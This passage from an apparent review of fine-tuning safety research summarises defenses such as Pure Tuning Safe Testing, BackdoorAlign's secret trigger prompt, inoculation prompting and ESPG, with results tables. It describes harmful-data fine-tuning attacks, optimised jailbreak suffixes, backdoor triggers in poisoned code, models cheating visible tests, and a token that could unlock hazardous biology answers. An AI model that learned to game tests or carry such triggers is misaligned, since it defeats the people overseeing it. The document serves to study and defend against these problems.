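PACT's value on benign data is also unknown, because ordinary fine-tuning on the news data without harmful examples raised the ASR only from 7% to 8%, so there was almost no damage for PACT to prevent.

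### Spending less of the loss on long answers

Heimann and Jacob did measure a loss of refusals after benign fine-tuning, and they reduced it with a much simpler change. In GSM8K, each answer consists of a long worked solution and a short final result, such as "42". The final results make up only 5.09% of the tokens, so in ordinary fine-tuning the worked solutions get about 95% of the weight in the loss. Group-balanced fine-tuning sets the shares directly. If group c has n_c tokens, its share is

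$$\frac{n_c^{\alpha}}{\sum_{c'} n_{c'}^{\alpha}}$$

and every token in the group gets an equal part of it. Setting α to 1 gives ordinary fine-tuning. Setting it to 0 gives each group half, which multiplies the weight of a token in the final result by 9.8 and roughly halves the weight of every other token. A negative α gives the smaller group more than half.

The table shows Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after training on GSM8K, averaged over five runs.

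| α | Loss on final results | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 95.5% | 19.8% | 58.2% |
| 1 (ordinary) | 5% | 81.0% | 7.3% | 68.4% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 82.9% | 7.8% | 67.8% |
| 0 | 50% | 85.7% | 10.2% | 67.4% |
| −0.5 | 81% | 89.2% | 11.3% | 64.8% |

Equal shares recovered 4.8 of the 14.5 points that ordinary fine-tuning had removed, and refusals increased in all five runs. Accuracy fell by one point, which could be chance. Going further to −0.5 recovered more refusals, but accuracy fell by 3.6 points. Refusals of harmless requests also rose, though by less than refusals of harmful ones, so the model hadn't simply become more cautious about everything.

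This method has no safety-specific component. It needs no guardrail model, harmful examples or reference model, and it adds almost no computation. Heimann and Jacob don't establish why it protects refusals, but the first-token findings suggest a reason. A GSM8K answer opens with the worked solution, so shifting weight to the final result weakens the training signal on the first tokens, which determine whether a response is a refusal.

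The method suits only data in which a small, clearly marked part of each answer contains what the customer wants to teach. In Alpaca, which weakens refusals far more in some models, most of each answer is useful, so equal shares would put extra weight on the boilerplate. Heimann and Jacob tested the effect on refusals with one small model and one maths dataset, and don't claim the method would help with data like Alpaca.

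## Safety prompts added at deployment

A developer can also change only the prompt template, leaving the data and the loss as they are. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proposes Pure Tuning, Safe Testing (PTST), in which the developer fine-tunes the model without a safety prompt and adds one at deployment. This contradicts the usual advice to keep the template the same so that inputs at deployment resemble those used in training. PTST takes almost no extra effort, and in the paper's experiments it prevented most of the damage from benign fine-tuning.

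### Five ways to wrap a question

Lyu and colleagues compared five main templates on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table shows what the model receives when a user asks how many eggs are in three dozen. Italicized words stand for special markers and headings.

| Template | The question as the model receives it |
|---|---|
| Plain text | Question: How many eggs are in three dozen? Answer: |
| Alpaca text | Below is an instruction that describes a task … *instruction heading* How many eggs are in three dozen? *response heading* |
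| Plain chat | *user's turn opens* Question: How many eggs are in three dozen? *user's turn closes* |
| Alpaca chat | *user's turn and system prompt open* Below is an instruction that describes a task … *system prompt closes, instruction heading* How many eggs are in three dozen? *response heading, user's turn closes* |
| Safety chat | *user's turn and system prompt open* You are a helpful, respectful and honest assistant … *system prompt closes* Question: How many eggs are in three dozen? *user's turn closes* |

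The two text templates lack the markers that indicate a conversation to Llama 2. Only the last template contains a safety prompt, which Meta wrote for Llama 2 and which forbids harmful, unethical and illegal content, among other things. Meta used this prompt in all the evaluations in its Llama 2 report, but later removed it as the default because it made the model less helpful.

### Training on maths with and without the safety prompt

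The main experiment used the maths problems in GSM8K. Lyu and colleagues wanted data that a developer would have a reason to use. They ruled out Alpaca because full fine-tuning on it cut Llama-2-7B-Chat's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, from 82.92% to 26.32%.

They trained the model for six epochs with each template, using three random seeds, and tested each trained model with all five templates. GPT-4 scored the answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted towards the attack success rate (ASR).

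AdvBench missed much of the damage. A model trained and tested with plain chat had an ASR of only 0.26% on it. The researchers therefore wrote DirectHarm4, a set of 400 blunt requests, with 100 each about malware, illegal drugs, phishing and disinformation. The same model's ASR on this set was 11.00%. They chose the four subjects from about ten because fine-tuned models complied most readily with requests about them, so the rates are probably higher than for harmful requests in general.

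Each cell gives the ASR on DirectHarm4, then accuracy on GSM8K.

| Training template | Tested with plain chat | Tested with Alpaca chat | Tested with safety chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.75% / 20.32% | 4.75% / 20.62% | 0% / 6.52% |
| Plain text | 7.83% / 31.94% | 9.42% / 27.02% | 0.42% / 23.76% |
| Alpaca text | 4.92% / 21.31% | 11.00% / 32.22% | 0.08% / 23.98% |
| Plain chat | 11.00% / 33.39% | 20.50% / 24.74% | 1.08% / 30.00% |
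| Alpaca chat | 8.08% / 15.57% | 46.42% / 33.08% | 1.00% / 21.76% |
| Safety chat | 6.83% / 31.59% | 18.92% / 31.01% | 18.08% / 33.51% |

Following the usual advice to keep the safety prompt in both training and testing gave an ASR of 18.08%, worse than the 11.00% from never using the prompt. Training with plain chat and adding the safety prompt only in testing gave 1.08%, which means the model complied with about four of the 400 requests instead of 72. This difference is far larger than the variation between seeds.

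Maths accuracy was 30.00% with PTST, compared with 33.51% when the safety prompt was present throughout. The original model's best score was 20.62%, so PTST kept about three-quarters of the improvement.

The loss in task performance depends heavily on the training template. With the safety prompt added, Alpaca chat and plain chat gave nearly the same attack success rate, but the model trained with Alpaca chat solved only 21.76% of the maths problems, barely more than the original model. A developer who measured only safety would not notice this.

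Other safety prompts worked better. Self-Reminder puts a request for responsible behaviour both before and after the user's question. Training with the plain chat template and adding Self-Reminder only at testing gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.17% and an accuracy of 31.26%. Using Self-Reminder in both training and testing gave an ASR of 21.50% and an accuracy of 30.07%, so PTST did not reduce accuracy in this case.

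PTST gave less protection against jailbreaks. The test used 100 harmful requests, each followed by a string of characters that an algorithm had optimised to get past the original model's refusals. The model trained with the plain chat template complied with 36.67% of them when tested with the same template and 15.00% when tested with the safety prompt. The original model complied with 2% when tested with the safety prompt.

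Pure Tuning, Safe Testing (PTST) worked better than stopping training early. When the researchers used the same template for fine-tuning and testing, maths accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) generally rose together over the six epochs, so stopping earlier improved safety but lost some accuracy. With PTST, the ASR stayed low throughout.

### Other models and datasets

The next table compares using a safety prompt in both phases with PTST, where each PTST run uses plain chat for training. Each cell gives the ASR on DirectHarm4, followed by the task score. The score is accuracy except for ChatDoctor, where it measures how similar the model's answers are to the doctors'. ChatDoctor is a set of real conversations between patients and doctors. OpenOrca contains general questions with worked reasoning, and its score is accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

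| Model and data | Original model, safety prompt | Prompt in both phases | Prompt only in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 0.75% / 69.45% | 27.00% / 73.09% | 4.50% / 72.40% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 4.50% / 28.13% | 48.00% / 51.86% | 19.00% / 51.55% |
| Llama-2-7B, ChatDoctor | 1.05% / 0.826 | 3.75% / 0.846 | 1.50% / 0.846 |
| Llama-2-7B, OpenOrca | 0.75% / 20.05% | 21.50% / 40.53% | 2.50% / 46.84% |

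PTST lowered the ASR in every case. GPT-3.5 Turbo already solved 71.11% of the maths problems without a safety prompt, so training had little room to improve its accuracy, and the result provides little evidence of how much PTST reduces accuracy on tasks that are hard for the model. Lyu and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 to 40,000 problems from Orca-Math, a larger and more varied set. PTST again had a lower ASR than the other arrangements at similar accuracy.

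The ChatDoctor result is weak evidence because the training caused so little damage. The OpenOrca result is more informative, although it comes from a single run. After training on 600,000 examples, the model was more accurate and much safer with PTST than with the safety prompt in both training and testing.

The results are least encouraging for Mistral, where PTST reduced the ASR from 48.00% to 19.00%, still four times the original model's rate. Training with the plain text template instead of the plain chat template lowered the ASR to 5.75% and reduced accuracy only to 49.36%. On Llama 2, the plain text template reduced accuracy much more. A developer would therefore have to try several training templates on each model and test both safety and task performance.

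### Why leaving the prompt out may help

Lyu and colleagues write that they understand little about why PTST works. One plausible explanation is that the fine-tuning loss depends on the system prompt as well as the question. Training on maths problems that all follow the safety prompt teaches the model to answer directly after that prompt. Leaving the prompt out of training changes the model's behaviour after it only indirectly, so more of the model's tendency to refuse when the prompt is present may survive.

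The first table fits this explanation, because for each of the three chat templates used in testing, the ASR was highest when the model had trained with the same template. But changing the template isn't enough by itself to preserve safety. The model trained with plain chat became less safe when tested with Alpaca chat, where its ASR rose from 11.00% to 20.50%.

The new template may work partly by making the model lose what it learned from fine-tuning, good and bad alike. This would fit the drop in maths accuracy with some pairs of templates. It can't be the whole explanation, because Self-Reminder kept nearly all the improvement in maths while almost eliminating the harmful answers. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the model can combine a skill learned under one template with the caution prompted by another, but they did not examine its internal states to check.

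Training with one safety prompt and deploying with a different one is also not enough. After training with Meta's safety prompt, the model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 6.92% with Self-Reminder, compared with 0.17% after training with plain chat. After training with Self-Reminder, its ASR with Meta's prompt was 10.08%, compared with 1.08% after training with plain chat. The model seems to learn something that carries over from one safety prompt to another, so exact wording alone is unlikely to explain the results.

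The researchers found the same pattern on both Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo with two more prompts: a shorter version of Meta's, and one from the MPT family of models that describes the assistant only as giving "helpful and honest answers". PTST preserved safety even with the MPT prompt, which doesn't mention harm, so an explicit instruction to refuse may not be essential.

Given these results, a customer of a fine-tuning service might lose the protection by conscientiously putting a safety prompt in every training example, and the provider couldn't fully restore it by adding a different safety prompt later. The provider could delete system prompts from the uploaded data, but those prompts may also contain instructions the customer's task needs.

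### Maths problems that turn into harmful requests

A provider can combine PTST with safety examples, though PTST does not require them. Lyu and colleagues added the 2,483 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' experiment to GSM8K. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for six epochs on the maths problems and one epoch on the safety examples, using the same template for both.

Most of those safety examples are single-sentence requests, like those in AdvBench and DirectHarm4. To test the model on less familiar requests, the researchers had GPT-4 write GSM-Danger, a set of 100 prompts that start like a GSM8K problem and end with a harmful request. In one, Billy works out how many packs of beer to buy for a party, then wants a post inviting his friends to a drunk-driving competition. Each table cell gives the ASR without safety examples, followed by the ASR with them.

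| Template in training, then in use | DirectHarm4 | GSM-Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chat, plain chat | 11.00% → 0.25% | 22% → 14% |
| Safety chat, safety chat | 15.75% → 2.50% | 38% → 12% |
| Plain chat, safety chat (PTST) | 1.83% → 0.75% | 5% → 4% |
| Alpaca chat, safety chat (PTST) | 2.00% → 0.75% | 1% → 1% |

The safety examples nearly eliminated failures on direct requests, whichever templates the researchers used. The attack success rate on AdvBench fell to 0%. The examples did not lower accuracy when the researchers used the safety chat template for both fine-tuning and testing, and the model solved 34.27% of the maths problems in that run.

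On GSM-Danger, the safety examples helped much less. With the safety prompt in both fine-tuning and deployment, the ASR was still 12%, compared with 4% for PTST after training with plain chat. The difference is only eight requests in a single run, so it could partly be chance. The evidence for PTST is stronger without safety examples, where the ASR was 38% with the prompt in both phases and 5% with it only at deployment.

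This fits Eiras and colleagues' finding that safety examples work best in the customer's own format. A model trained to answer thousands of maths problems may start answering anything that looks like one before it reaches the harmful part. Lyu and colleagues did not try safety examples written as maths problems, which might have closed much of the gap. GSM-Danger is also a narrow test, since every item asks for a social media post that encourages dangerous behaviour.

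### BackdoorAlign's secret prompt

A provider can also train the model to associate a particular prompt with refusing. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) describe such a method, BackdoorAlign, in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that usually causes harmful behaviour, but here it causes the model to refuse.

The provider puts a secret prompt b in front of the system prompt in every safety example, and leaves the customer's examples unchanged:

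$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i\in D_{\text{user}}}-\log p\left(a_i\mid[s_i,u_i];\theta+\Delta\theta\right)+\sum_{i\in D_{\text{safe}}}-\log p\left(a_i\mid[b\,\Vert\,s_i,u_i];\theta+\Delta\theta\right)$$

The symbol ‖ means that b comes directly before s. Once the model is deployed, the provider adds b to every conversation without showing it to the user. As in PTST, the customer's training examples never appear with the prompt that protects the finished model, but BackdoorAlign also trains the model to refuse after that prompt.

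Wang and colleagues made the prompt b from 150 random tokens so that customers couldn't guess it. A customer who knew the prompt could include it in harmful training examples and break its association with safe answers. They fine-tuned two models on the 100 openly harmful examples from Qi and colleagues' experiment plus 11 safety examples, one for each category of harm. They then tested the models on 275 requests from the same collection as the safety examples. They counted an answer as a successful attack if it contained no standard refusal phrase.

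| Training | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.27% | 5.45% |
| Harmful examples | 94.91% | 75.64% |
| With 11 ordinary safety examples | 34.91% | 60.00% |
| With 11 BackdoorAlign examples | 3.64% | 14.91% |

BackdoorAlign brought Llama 2 almost back to its original attack success rate (ASR) and worked far better than ordinary safety examples on both models. The methods ranked in the same order when GPT-4 rated how harmful the answers were. Llama 2's score on a test of general conversation fell from 7.16 to 6.25 out of 10 after BackdoorAlign training, but it fell to 6.02 after training on the harmful examples alone, so the secret prompt was probably not the cause.

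Two further tests show that the BackdoorAlign model learned to connect the secret prompt with refusing. Adding the prompt to a model trained with ordinary safety examples barely changed its ASR (33.09%, against 34.91% without it), so the random text had little effect by itself. Removing the prompt from the BackdoorAlign model raised its ASR from 3.64% to 26.18%, although some of the protection remained.

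Meta's safety prompt worked about as well as the random tokens. Its attack success rate (ASR) was 7.64%, a difference of only about 11 requests. Random text may still be the better choice because customers are likely to know Meta's prompt. The choice of safety examples made more difference. The ASR was 20.73% with 11 examples written by a language model instead of chosen by category.

BackdoorAlign also worked on data closer to what customers might upload. When Wang and colleagues mixed the 100 harmful examples with 1,000 dialogue summaries, Llama 2's ASR was 72.00% without protection, 22.55% with ordinary safety examples and 10.55% with BackdoorAlign. On identity-shifting data, the method lowered the ASR from 89.45% to 0.36%.

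The researchers also added 55 BackdoorAlign examples to purely benign datasets of 1,000 summaries or database queries. The attack success rate fell from 6.55% to 0.73% for the summaries and from 8.73% to 0.73% for the queries, while ROUGE-1, which runs from 0 to 1, dropped by about 0.03. It is unclear how much the secret prompt contributed, because the researchers did not compare these results with adding 55 ordinary safety examples. Both final rates were also below the original model's 3.27%, which could mean more over-refusal, but the researchers did not measure it.

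### Tests by other teams

Both methods have had mixed results elsewhere. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested them on three models trained with LoRA to judge film reviews. The training sets contained 1,000 examples, 5% to 25% of them harmful. The table shows the average share of answers to harmful requests that Llama Guard labelled unsafe. BackdoorAlign and the ordinary mix each had 100 safety examples, while PTST had none.

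| Training | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 49.36% | 53.06% | 45.52% |
| Ordinary safety examples | 22.84% | 31.58% | 30.26% |
| BackdoorAlign | 15.16% | 6.04% | 42.14% |
| PTST | 11.70% | 16.26% | 9.82% |

PTST did better than ordinary safety examples on all three models, even though it was designed for benign data. It became less effective as the share of harmful data grew. On Gemma, 3.7% of answers were unsafe when 5% of the data were harmful, and 19.7% when 25% were. PTST also lowered Gemma's accuracy by 2.6 points on maths and 3.7 points on sorting news articles by topic. Yi and colleagues' own method, SafeGrad, removes the part of each update that conflicts with safety examples. It left only 4.02% of Gemma's answers unsafe on the film reviews.

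This experiment doesn't test the central claim of PTST. It includes no comparison with a model that had the safety prompt during both fine-tuning and deployment, so the benefit may come simply from having a safety prompt at deployment. All the datasets also contained harmful examples, so the experiment doesn't show what happens after benign fine-tuning.

BackdoorAlign looks less dependable. It barely helped Qwen2.5 in the test above, and it did badly on Llama 2 in another experiment. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained four models to sort news articles, using 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model with the best original results, BackdoorAlign lowered the share of unsafe answers only from 17.6% to 16.4%. When the harmful examples came from AdvBench instead, the share was 16.0% with BackdoorAlign and 11.2% without it.

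The two teams also disagree about which models BackdoorAlign protects. Yang and colleagues found that it worked well on Qwen-2, lowering the share of unsafe answers from 49.2% to 8.4%. On Llama-3, they found that 30.8% of answers were still unsafe, whereas Yi and colleagues measured 6.04%. The experiments used different training tasks and harmful data, and Yang's team used a learning rate five times higher. The learning rate may matter a great deal, because Yang's team found that BackdoorAlign worked well only within a narrow range of rates. Both teams were promoting their own methods and may have spent less effort finding good settings for BackdoorAlign.

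The original PTST experiments used models from 2023, and the newest model in these later tests is Gemma 3, released in 2025. Nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison on benign data, with the safety prompt present or absent in each phase, on a model from 2025 or 2026. It is unknown whether PTST still helps models with stronger safety training, or reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer.

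### Who controls the prompt

Both methods depend on whoever runs the model. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the model's owner chose the template and users could not change it. A company that fine-tunes a model and offers it through its own website can meet this condition by adding the safety prompt on its own servers, where users cannot remove it.

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the safety prompt. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives this as a limitation of BackdoorAlign, and it also applies to PTST. PTST's fine-tuned weights are the same as those from ordinary training with plain chat, so they are no safer. Without the safety prompt, the PTST model trained on GSM8K with plain chat would have an ASR of 11.00% instead of 1.08%, and the one trained on OpenOrca would have an ASR of 36.25% instead of 2.50%.

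The prompt could also be lost by accident if a developer replaces the system prompt to change the model's tone, or moves the model to software that applies a different template. Nothing would look wrong on ordinary requests, and the model might even become more helpful. For this reason, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, train the model with a safety prompt and test it without one, the reverse of adding the prompt at deployment.

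## Prompts used only during training

A developer can also include a prompt in the training data and leave it out when the model is in use. Inoculation prompting pairs bad training examples with an instruction to misbehave, so that the model links the bad behaviour to the prompt rather than to its ordinary way of answering. ESPG, the method from Latif and colleagues, instead adds an instruction to be safe, in the hope that the model will stay safe without it.

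### One training example with and without the prompt

Two teams developed inoculation prompting independently and published it in October 2025 under the same main title. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) gives the simplest example, in which a language model rewrote the answers to GSM8K maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the rewritten answer gives the total as "72 CLIPS EN TOTAL".

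Suppose a developer has maths questions answered in Spanish and in capital letters, and wants a model to learn the capitals but not the Spanish. Ordinary fine-tuning on these examples teaches both, and the model then uses both on questions unrelated to maths. Inoculation prompting adds the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" during training, without changing the questions or answers. The developer removes the prompt after training. GPT-4.1 trained this way answered ordinary questions in English, often in capitals.

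This might work because the prompt already makes the Spanish likely, so training has little left to change. As an invented example, suppose the model gives a Spanish first word a probability of 0.001 without the prompt. The loss on that word is then 6.91, and training pushes its score up with a strength of 0.999. If the prompt raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11 and the strength of the push falls to 0.1. Training still has to teach the capitals, which the prompt doesn't mention.

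A training prompt that mentions one trait can also affect how well the model learns another. GPT-4.1 learned to write in capitals less well when the prompt mentioned Spanish. When Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model wrote in capitalised English 35% of the time with an ordinary system prompt, and 75% of the time when that prompt also told it to be concise.

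### Results on misaligned and flawed data

Tan and colleagues then studied emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, on answers that cheat at a task, and on answers expressing unpopular tastes in art and music. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced misaligned answers to general questions in all three cases, though the models still learned the narrow behavior, such as writing insecure code. The third dataset is the most relevant to benign fine-tuning, because training on it without the prompt made the model misaligned even though the tastes it expresses, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, are harmless.

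The method also worked against a hidden trigger. The team mixed 6,000 insecure code examples that contained a special marker with 6,000 secure ones that didn't. Training with a prompt that described an assistant that turns evil when it sees "an unusual token" largely disabled the trigger. A provider could therefore use the method without knowing the marker, but would need to suspect that one exists, because prompts that didn't mention a trigger were much less effective.

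*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar et al., 2025) tested whether a model can learn a useful skill from flawed data. In the main experiment, the base version of Qwen2-7B was trained only on Python solutions that cheat: they pass the one visible test by returning its expected value and fail on anything else. The inoculation prompt asked for that kind of code. With two of the four prompts, the model wrote more correct programs after training than before. It had presumably learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the examples without adopting the cheating.

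Training-only prompts had similar benefits for three other flaws: reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, agreement with users' wrong answers, and abusive replies on Reddit. The wording mattered a great deal. The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong answers, but it worked much less well when "Respond" replaced "Behave".

### A formula for choosing the prompt

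Wichers and colleagues sketch a formula for the effect. Let T₀ be how often the original model shows a trait without the prompt, T_s how often it shows the trait with the prompt, and T* how strongly the training rewards the trait. They assume that training brings the trait up to T* when the prompt is present, and that a fixed share k of this change carries over when the prompt is absent:

$$T_{\text{after}}=T_0+k\,(T^{*}-T_s)$$

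Suppose a model cheats 5% of the time before training, every training answer contains cheating, and k is 1. If the prompt makes the original model cheat 80% of the time, the trained model will cheat 25% of the time without the prompt. If the prompt has no effect on the original model, the trained model will cheat 100% of the time without it. A developer can therefore compare prompts before training and choose the one that most increases the unwanted behaviour. In four tests, the correlation between how much a prompt increased the behaviour before training and how well it protected against it afterwards ranged from 0.57 to 0.90.

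Tan and colleagues' experiments also suggest that a prompt works only if it makes the trait more likely. A prompt that closely resembled a working one but omitted the flaw in the code gave no protection. In another test, they first taught a model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked about as well as one that explicitly mentioned Spanish.

The coding experiment doesn't fit the formula. None of the inoculation prompts made the original Qwen2 model cheat, so they should have given no protection, yet they worked. Wichers and colleagues point out that this base model doesn't follow such instructions. It may have learned to follow them early in training, and the prompts could then have taken effect, but the researchers did not test this.

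### Related prompts bring the trait back

Inoculation hides a trait more than it removes it. Tan and colleagues' inoculated insecure-code model became misaligned again when given the system prompt "You are evil", and also when given "You write secure code", which describes the opposite of the training data.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness with three datasets: insecure code, obvious lies and a Hitler persona. The inoculated models looked aligned on standard questions, but misalignment returned with the inoculation prompt and with harmless prompts of a similar form. It still occurred, though less often, when the model had written the training answers itself or when the answers included reasoning. This matters outside the laboratory because, according to the paper, Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in the reward-based training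 of its production models.

Adding good data to the training set can leave a similar problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but it did so 22.3% of the time when a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings. A provider that uses any of these methods should test the model with prompts that resemble the training data.

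### Model size and narrow tasks

Kaczér and colleagues tested inoculation prompting on the four sets of bad examples they used for Interleaving++. The table shows the share of misaligned answers after ordinary fine-tuning (left) and after fine-tuning with the inoculation prompt (right), each from a single run. "Same subject" means questions on the subject of the training data.

| Bad training data | 7B model, general questions | 32B model, general questions | 7B model, same subject | 32B model, same subject |
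|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.01% → 1.92% | 4.18% → 1.63% | 51.60% → 53.17% | 56.67% → 54.70% |
| Legal advice | 25.29% → 16.46% | 40.83% → 4.50% | 22.73% → 18.07% | 31.33% → 14.88% |
| Medical advice | 19.75% → 9.75% | 35.42% → 5.79% | 51.73% → 52.47% | 64.33% → 44.59% |
| Security advice | 26.25% → 17.88% | 40.83% → 6.25% | 16.83% → 14.67% | 25.33% → 12.70% |

On the three kinds of advice, the prompt removed 84% to 89% of the general misalignment in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but only 32% to 51% in the 7-billion-parameter one. The larger model may be better at playing an evil assistant when told to, which would make the bad answers less surprising.

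The prompt also kept the larger model from fully learning to give bad advice. Kaczér and colleagues count this as a drawback, but many providers would welcome it. An evil assistant would plausibly give dangerous medical advice, so the prompt describes this narrow behaviour as well as the broad one. It may describe subtly flawed code less well, which could explain why the model learned to write such code almost as well as it did without the prompt.

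Training with the prompt didn't lower scores on harmless tasks. The 7B model scored 43.0% on questions in Faroese, compared with 41.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. A smaller model trained on maths with reinforcement learning scored 91.0% with the prompt and 90.7% without it.

### Little evidence on refusals

None of these experiments tests whether inoculation prompting preserves an aligned model's refusals when a customer's data would otherwise weaken them. The two original teams only checked for side effects, using StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests. After training on insecure code, Tan and colleagues' inoculated GPT-4.1 gave slightly more harmful answers than the version trained without the prompt, but the difference was not statistically significant.

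In Wichers and colleagues' experiments, inoculation slightly reduced harmful compliance in Qwen2-7B and Mixtral after training on the cheating code, but increased it in Qwen2.5-7B. It made no significant difference after training on the Reddit replies. All the models except Mixtral were base models, which have few refusals to preserve.

Tan and colleagues predicted that inoculation would cause a model to lose some of its refusals, because a model trained under an instruction to be evil may learn to comply with such instructions. They suggest inoculating before safety training, but a fine-tuning service can't do that because its customers start from a model that has already had safety training. The service would have to restore refusals afterwards. An aligned model may also refuse to obey a prompt such as "Answer every harmful request in full". T_s would then stay close to T₀, and according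 to the formula the prompt would give little protection.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) aims to make a model refuse questions about hazardous biology. Its training data pair each dangerous question both with a refusal and with a special token followed by the dangerous answer. The developer omits the token when the model is in use, so the model should refuse. This reverses BackdoorAlign, which pairs its hidden text with safe answers. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer could presumably insert the token and get the dangerous answers.

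### ESPG trains with a safety prompt

Latif and colleagues want a model that stays safe when the user leaves out the safety prompt, as users of open-weight models can. They worked with VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model that was less safe than Qwen2.5-3B, the model its developers started from. Their method, ESPG (evolution strategies with a post-training guardrail), therefore repairs a model after training rather than protecting it during a customer's fine-tuning job. The "guardrail" is a safety prompt, not a classifier. It tells the model to decide first whether a request is safe, then refuse or help.

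The training set has 30 prompts, 15 harmful and 15 benign, and no model answers to imitate. VibeThinker writes its own answers, and Claude Opus 4.8 grades them from 1 to 5. For a harmful request, the reward depends on how much harmful help the final answer (g_ans) and the visible reasoning (g_tr) contain:

$$r=0.75\cdot\frac{5-g_{\text{ans}}}{4}+0.25\cdot\frac{5-g_{\text{tr}}}{4}$$

For a harmful request, a refusal gets a reward of 1 if neither the refusal nor the reasoning before it contains harmful content. The reward drops to 0.75 if the reasoning is fully harmful, because a user can read it. For a benign request, the reward rises from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a fully helpful answer, which discourages over-refusal. An unfinished response gets 0.

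In each round, ESPG makes 30 copies of the model and adds a little random noise to the weights of each. Every copy answers ten prompts. The method then moves the weights towards the noise that earned above-average rewards:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\alpha\left[\hat g+\lambda\,(\theta_{\text{start}}-\theta)\right]$$

Here ĝ is the direction estimated from the rewards, α is the step size, and the last term pulls the weights back towards the starting model with strength λ. The safety prompt leads some copies to refuse harmful requests and earn a higher reward. If every copy complied, all would earn the same low reward and the method would have nothing to learn from.

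The test used 200 other harmful requests, with eight responses to each and no safety prompt. Latif and colleagues also tried the method without the pull towards the starting weights. In addition, they tried GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, with the same reward and safety prompt.

| Model | Unsafe responses | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 15.4% | 93.0% |
| Evolution strategies, no pull | 13.8% | 91.5% |
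| ESPG | 9.9% | 92.5% |
| GRPO | 15.2% | 88.0% |

ESPG reduced unsafe responses by about a third and gave one fewer correct answer on 200 maths problems. Its rate of unsafe responses is close to Qwen2.5-3B's 10.5%. The comparison with GRPO is less informative because the GRPO run used 1,000 prompts and a different amount of training.

Latif and colleagues list several reasons for caution. They trained each model with only one random seed and had already tested earlier versions on the same requests. The same Claude model graded both training and test answers, so VibeThinker may have partly learned to write answers that this grader scores well. They also had no independent test of over-refusal, because their harmless prompts included the 15 used in training.

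### Whether the findings conflict

Inoculation prompting and Pure Tuning, Safe Testing (PTST) both depend on a model's new behaviour staying partly tied to the prompt used in training. When Wichers and colleagues compared the two directly, all their inoculation prompts did better than PTST on the cheating code, and four out of five did better on the abusive replies. This doesn't contradict the earlier results for PTST, because Lyu and colleagues designed it for benign data and measured refusals, whereas all or nearly all the examples in these datasets showed the unwanted behaviour. A developer can also combine the methods by training with a prompt that asks for bad behaviour and then deploying the model with one that asks for good behaviour.

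If habits stay tied to the training prompt, refusals that a model practises under a safety prompt should partly disappear when that prompt is removed. The formula leads to the same prediction when T stands for refusals, because the safety prompt already brings T_s close to T*, which leaves little to carry over. GRPO's result fits this prediction. The small gain without the pull towards the starting weights also fits, though that gain could be chance, but ESPG's larger gain is harder to reconcile with the prediction.

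The difference in training signal may explain why the findings differ. In imitation training, the answer is fixed, and the prompt changes only the probability the model gives it. In reward training, the model writes the answer itself, so the prompt affects which answers can be rewarded. The findings therefore don't contradict each other outright, but nobody has shown that the safety prompt caused ESPG's gain. Latif and colleagues' only run without the prompt was exploratory and had an unsafe rate of 16.3% after 50 rounds, whereas the ESPG model in the table had trained for 150.

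Lyu and colleagues' maths experiment happens to include the same arrangement, but with training by imitation. Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 6.83% of harmful requests when it was trained with Meta's safety prompt and tested without it. The PTST model, which was trained without the prompt, complied with 11.00% when it was also tested without it. So if users can remove the prompt, training with it looks better than PTST.

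## Comparing the methods and measuring safety

The people who develop a protection usually run the tests that compare it with other methods. Two of the widest comparisons used similar mixes of data but reached opposite conclusions about adding safety examples, the simplest method. That disagreement is too large to be noise, but many smaller differences between methods could be noise, because a model's safety score changes with the random seed, the test questions and the judge.

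### Eight protections on one mix of data

*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on a 9:1:1 mix of GSM8K maths problems, harmful examples from PureBad, and safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues. The mix imitates a case where an honest customer has some bad data and the provider has trusted safety data. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4o judged safe and the share of maths problems solved. It again includes Safe LoRA and Vaccine, which work on the model itself, for comparison.

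| Method | HEx-PHI safety | AdvBench safety | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety examples alone | 73.94% | 89.50% | 34.95% |
| Rejection sampling | 83.33% | 94.23% | 35.56% |
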